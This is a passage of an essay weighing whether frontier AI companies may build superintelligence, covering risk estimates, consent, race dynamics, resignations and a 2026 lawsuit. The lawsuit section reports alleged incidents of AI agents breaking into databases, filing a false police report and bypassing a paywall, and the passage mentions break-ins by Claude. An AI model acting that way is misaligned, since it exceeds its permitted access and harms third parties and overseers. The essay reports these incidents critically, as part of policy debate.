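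*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting what it will do, and the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive. But premise one only concerns what a developer has reason to think. A developer might be 80% sure that the risk is zero and leave a 20% chance that Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% is right. It should then put the risk at 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. To reject premise one, it would have to be almost certain that the worried half of its field is wrong,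 and no frontier developer has published evidence to justify that confidence.

### Whether anyone could have a plan yet

A detailed plan for superintelligence might be worthless today, because the system does not exist and its design may surprise everyone. Nobody in 1903 could have written useful safety rules for jet airliners, for the same reason. On this view, OpenAI's practice of learning through gradual release is itself the plan, and premise two is false.

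The history of alignment research gives this objection some support. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they mostly worked on theory and ran small experiments. Since then, researchers have learned a great deal from models that companies built and released.

The objection is a good reason not to demand technical blueprints, but most of a plan doesn't require predicting how a superintelligence will work. A developer can decide today what evidence it would need before letting AI systems train their successor unsupervised, and who could order a halt. Aviation could learn from its crashes because there were always people left to investigate them. A developer that learns from its mistakes therefore needs a way to recognise when the next one could kill everyone.

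Some lessons also have to be learned before release, as the OpenAI incident showed. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. He wrote this about two weeks after leaving the company.

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Premise two requires only a credible plan, which a developer could have without a solution if it planned to wait for one and its rules made it wait.

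### Consent

Premise three is less obvious than it sounds, because people impose risks on strangers every day without asking them. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian. Most people accept this because the risk of any one trip is tiny, pedestrians benefit from roads too, and elected governments decide who may drive and how fast. The risk from superintelligence isn't tiny by the companies' own account, and no legislature has decided how much of it a company may impose.

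Developers can't ask eight billion people for permission, and if they needed everyone's consent, one person could block the project. The realistic substitute is to have governments that answer to the people at risk decide. According to Radar Digital, Bengio has said that humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment, and he wants public control of the technology. The comparison fits because medical researchers need consent even when they expect the treatment to help.

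Karpf's question of who should set the pace is also partly about consent. Even if Amodei chose the right speed, the people who might die would have had no say in it.

### Lives saved and lives risked

The benefits of superintelligence could be enormous, and Amodei has personal reasons to want them soon. In his first pacing essay, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. People in his father's position could die because of a delay.

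A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. To be as generous as possible to the objection, assume that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Each year of delay then costs 60 million lives. If a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by x, it saves 8 billion × x lives in expectation, so the delay is worthwhile if

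x > 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If the risk is 10%, removing it would be worth a delay of up to 13 years. That limit rises to 27 years if superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths. These figures count only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to wait longer.

The benefits are therefore a reason to avoid delays that do little to reduce the risk. A developer that had cut the chance of extinction to one in a million should not wait another year to reduce it further, even though that is still far from Stuart Russell's target. But the companies' own researchers are discussing risks thousands of times larger, and at that level the reduction in risk from a year or two of useful delay easily outweighs the benefits lost by waiting.

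In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) thinks a pause would last much longer. In this view, AI is advancing quickly because of heavy investment, and a pause would scare investors off and be very hard to reverse. Only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would then push AI forward. Never developing superintelligence, wolajacy argues, would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

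This is a stronger objection than the general appeal to benefits. If a pause turned into a thirty-year drought, it would lead to 1.8 billion deaths under the generous assumption, more than the 800 million expected from a 10% risk. But the objection depends on a guess about investors, who so far have bid up Anthropic's share price on news of a delay. Chips would also keep improving during a drought, so it would cause a delay rather than the permanent loss that wolajacy fears most.

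Even if a company calculated that the expected benefits of building superintelligence outweighed the risks, that would not mean the people exposed to those risks had consented. A surgeon may not operate on someone who hasn't agreed, even if the operation would probably help. The company would do better to present its calculation to governments as an argument for going ahead than to treat it as permission to do so alone.

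### The argument that rivals would build it anyway

The companies' defence depends mostly on premise four. If a careless rival would build superintelligence anyway, a careful developer that joins the race may make everyone safer.

Amodei defended this position in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip design team, the end of the company's unilateral commitment to pause, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

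Much of this, Amodei replied, follows from his "race to the top" strategy of leading by example. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the strategy is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He also listed sacrifices that he thinks far outweigh Calvin's examples:

- Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.
- It blocks help with biological weapons aggressively, which costs it customers.
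- It delayed its Mythos model.
- It does not sell to companies based in China.
- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He agreed that the company could have handled some things better, including its letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins.

The list is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's position at the frontier makes the world safer, because a company can give up a lot for good practices and still do more harm by speeding up a race than those practices prevent.

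The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reports that a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders made a similar complaint shortly before Anthropic listed its shares. They said in a statement that Anthropic warns of AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

Scott Alexander, as quoted by Mowshowitz, argues more broadly against any duty to stop alone. He rejects the views that worried companies must stop even if the race continues without them, that worried employees must quit whatever their role, and that worried countries must restrict AI even if others don't. He objects that none of these views includes a plan for what happens if the race goes on.

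Alexander defends his view with analogies, which Pace quotes and tries to improve on. Alexander says that war is evil, but that nobody should demand that Ukraine surrender. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but thinks no country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace replies with an analogy in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, it would hardly reward the militia. Pace also imagines someone who works on AI safety at a company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company's own people are more upstanding.

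Pace's analogies fit AI companies better because the supposed good side is itself creating the danger. Ukraine does not risk killing everyone on Earth by fighting well. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing one, whereas an AI company intends to switch its system on. But Alexander's main worry still applies. If one company stops alone, someone worse might still build superintelligence, and no analogy can show how likely that is.

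Vitalik Buterin objects to the reasoning "We are the good guys, so we should get there first." He applies a test he says he learned from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. The reasoning fails the test because each competitor can believe it, and each will then race. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that this is already happening, with each American company claiming to be the only one that will use the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so a company should not put much weight on its belief that it is the exception.

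In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case resembling the companies' defence. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. Many people think George should accept, and Williams used the case to ask whether a person's principles can count for so little. By taking the job, George would at least slow the research down, because he is less keen than the other man. But a careful AI company has to work as fast as its rivals to stay at the front, so it can't assume that it slows the research down.

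### When a careful entrant makes things worse

A simple model shows what the "rivals" defence depends on. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first determines what happens, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only careless companies are racing. If a careful company joins with a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it wins, the overall risk falls to 15%.

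But another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If each year of safety research cuts the risk by a fifth, then losing a year multiplies it by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the careful newcomer brings superintelligence forward by one year, the overall risk is 18.75%, still slightly lower than if it had stayed out. If it brings it forward by two years, the risk is about 23.4%, which is higher than if it had stayed out.

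More generally, let w be the careful company's chance of winning, r its risk as a fraction of its rivals' risk, and k the factor by which haste multiplies everyone's risk. The careful company lowers the total risk if

k × (1 − w + w × r) < 1

The table shows how much haste can raise the risk before the careful company does more harm than good.

| Chance that the careful company wins | Its risk compared with its rivals' | Increase from haste that cancels the benefit |
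|---|---|---|
| 80% | Half | 67% |
| 50% | Half | 33% |
| 25% | Half | 14% |
| 50% | Nine-tenths | 5% |

The original 20% doesn't appear in the formula, so two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is should still reach the same verdict on whether the careful company helps if they agree on the other three numbers.

The race to the top adds a fourth number, how much safer the careful company's example makes its rivals. If it makes them a fifth safer, then in the case with even chances, haste could raise the risk by 54% before it cancelled the benefit. Amodei's claim about influence is therefore an important part of his defence. It would be better supported if Anthropic could show how much safer its influence had made its rivals, not only that they had adopted some of its practices.

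Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but there is some evidence about each. The leading American companies are closely matched, so none of them should assume it will win. Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much, which suggests that a careful company will come to resemble its rivals. Amodei has also conceded that leading speeds up the whole field. This evidence makes it hard to be confident that a careful entrant helps, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has done harm.

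If a company already in the race stopped today, rivals might hire its researchers and win its customers, so stopping would not undo the haste it caused by joining. Someone can therefore consistently believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake.

Even if the careful company lowers the total risk by building, its defence has two weaknesses. In the first example, the risk falls from 20% to 15%, which is still far more than anyone has agreed to. And the defence could excuse a company for continuing to build, but not for lacking a plan, because publishing its rules for when to stop would barely weaken its competitive position.

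### A duty to change the circumstances

Soares doesn't claim to know whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than others would. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*".

This is a better test for premise four than asking whether a company should stop tomorrow. A person who says "I had no choice" has a much weaker excuse if they could have created a better choice and didn't try. For an AI company, trying would mean using its money, influence and access to politicians to end the race, even if it lost its lead as a result.

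By this test, Anthropic's record is mixed. Its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and its public calls for a slowdown count in its favour. A draft bill it shared with Congress counts against it. Calvin says the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block dangerous systems. Not selling to Chinese companies may be sensible, but it helps the United States win the race rather than helping to end it.

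Soares published his criticism on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and his proposed law. The law would change the circumstances considerably, so it would be unfair to judge Anthropic only on what it did before the announcement. A good way to judge it now is by how hard it lobbies for the law and whether it accepts versions that would make it lose its lead.

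*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a reason not to rely on company leaders at all. The essay argues that if people could talk Elon Musk out of his optimism, he would not be running an AI company, and that the same is true of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. This probably underestimates how much leaders can change, as Amodei did in 2026. But there is a selection effect, because most people who thought the risk was unacceptable never started such companies.

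### Whether employees should leave

Bengio addressed his October essay to researchers at frontier companies, some of whom he trained. He says he is not judging those who stay, and he admits that he ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. But he writes that if they truly prioritise safety, it is time for them to leave.

Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's argument that it must get there before the others. He thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. He also thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

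He offers researchers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, so he is recruiting as well as advising. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a small sum for companies that sign deals worth hundreds of billions. Still, his offer and Benton's next job, at METR, both weaken the excuse that a safety researcher can do useful work only at a frontier company.

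Whether an employee should leave depends on what they do. In the model of a careful entrant, a researcher who makes training faster adds to the haste, so leaving would reduce it slightly. Someone who makes the company's models safer lowers r, so the company would be more dangerous without them. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character, which is closer to safety work than to speeding up training.

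Alexander is therefore right to object to a rule that every worried employee must quit, whatever their role. But resignations have effects the model leaves out. Coxon's resignation started a public argument in which Anthropic's staff were more candid than years of official documents had been. Hubinger showed that a safety researcher who stays can have some of the same effect.

### The lawsuit

Four nonprofits are trying to turn the moral argument into a legal one. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier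 AI* (2026).

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. This would be an unusual use of a law that people mostly invoke against misleading adverts and hidden fees.

The case follows the four premises fairly closely. The plaintiffs quote the executives' warnings to show that the companies know about the danger. To show that precautions are failing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the OpenAI incident and lists others. The plaintiffs allege that in these other incidents, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia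 police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

These incidents are good evidence that companies lose control of their agents, but it would take much more to show that this could lead to extinction. A judge may stop a company from running agents that break into databases and still refuse to halt research because of a system nobody has built. The judge could also consider the benefits, since California courts have often weighed a practice's harm against its usefulness when deciding whether it is unfair.

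To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff time to deal with the problem. The nonprofits may therefore be able to sue, though diverted staff time is a strange basis for a case about a danger to everyone.

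The case targets five rivals at once, which is its cleverest feature. If an order applied to only one company, that company could argue that the others would go on without it. An order against all five would remove much of that defence, and companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did would get what they asked for. Such an order would not bind developers in China or American companies that are not defendants.

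A judge who granted a freeze would probably also have to decide what the companies must show before resuming. The companies' own policies are mostly vague about this. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.
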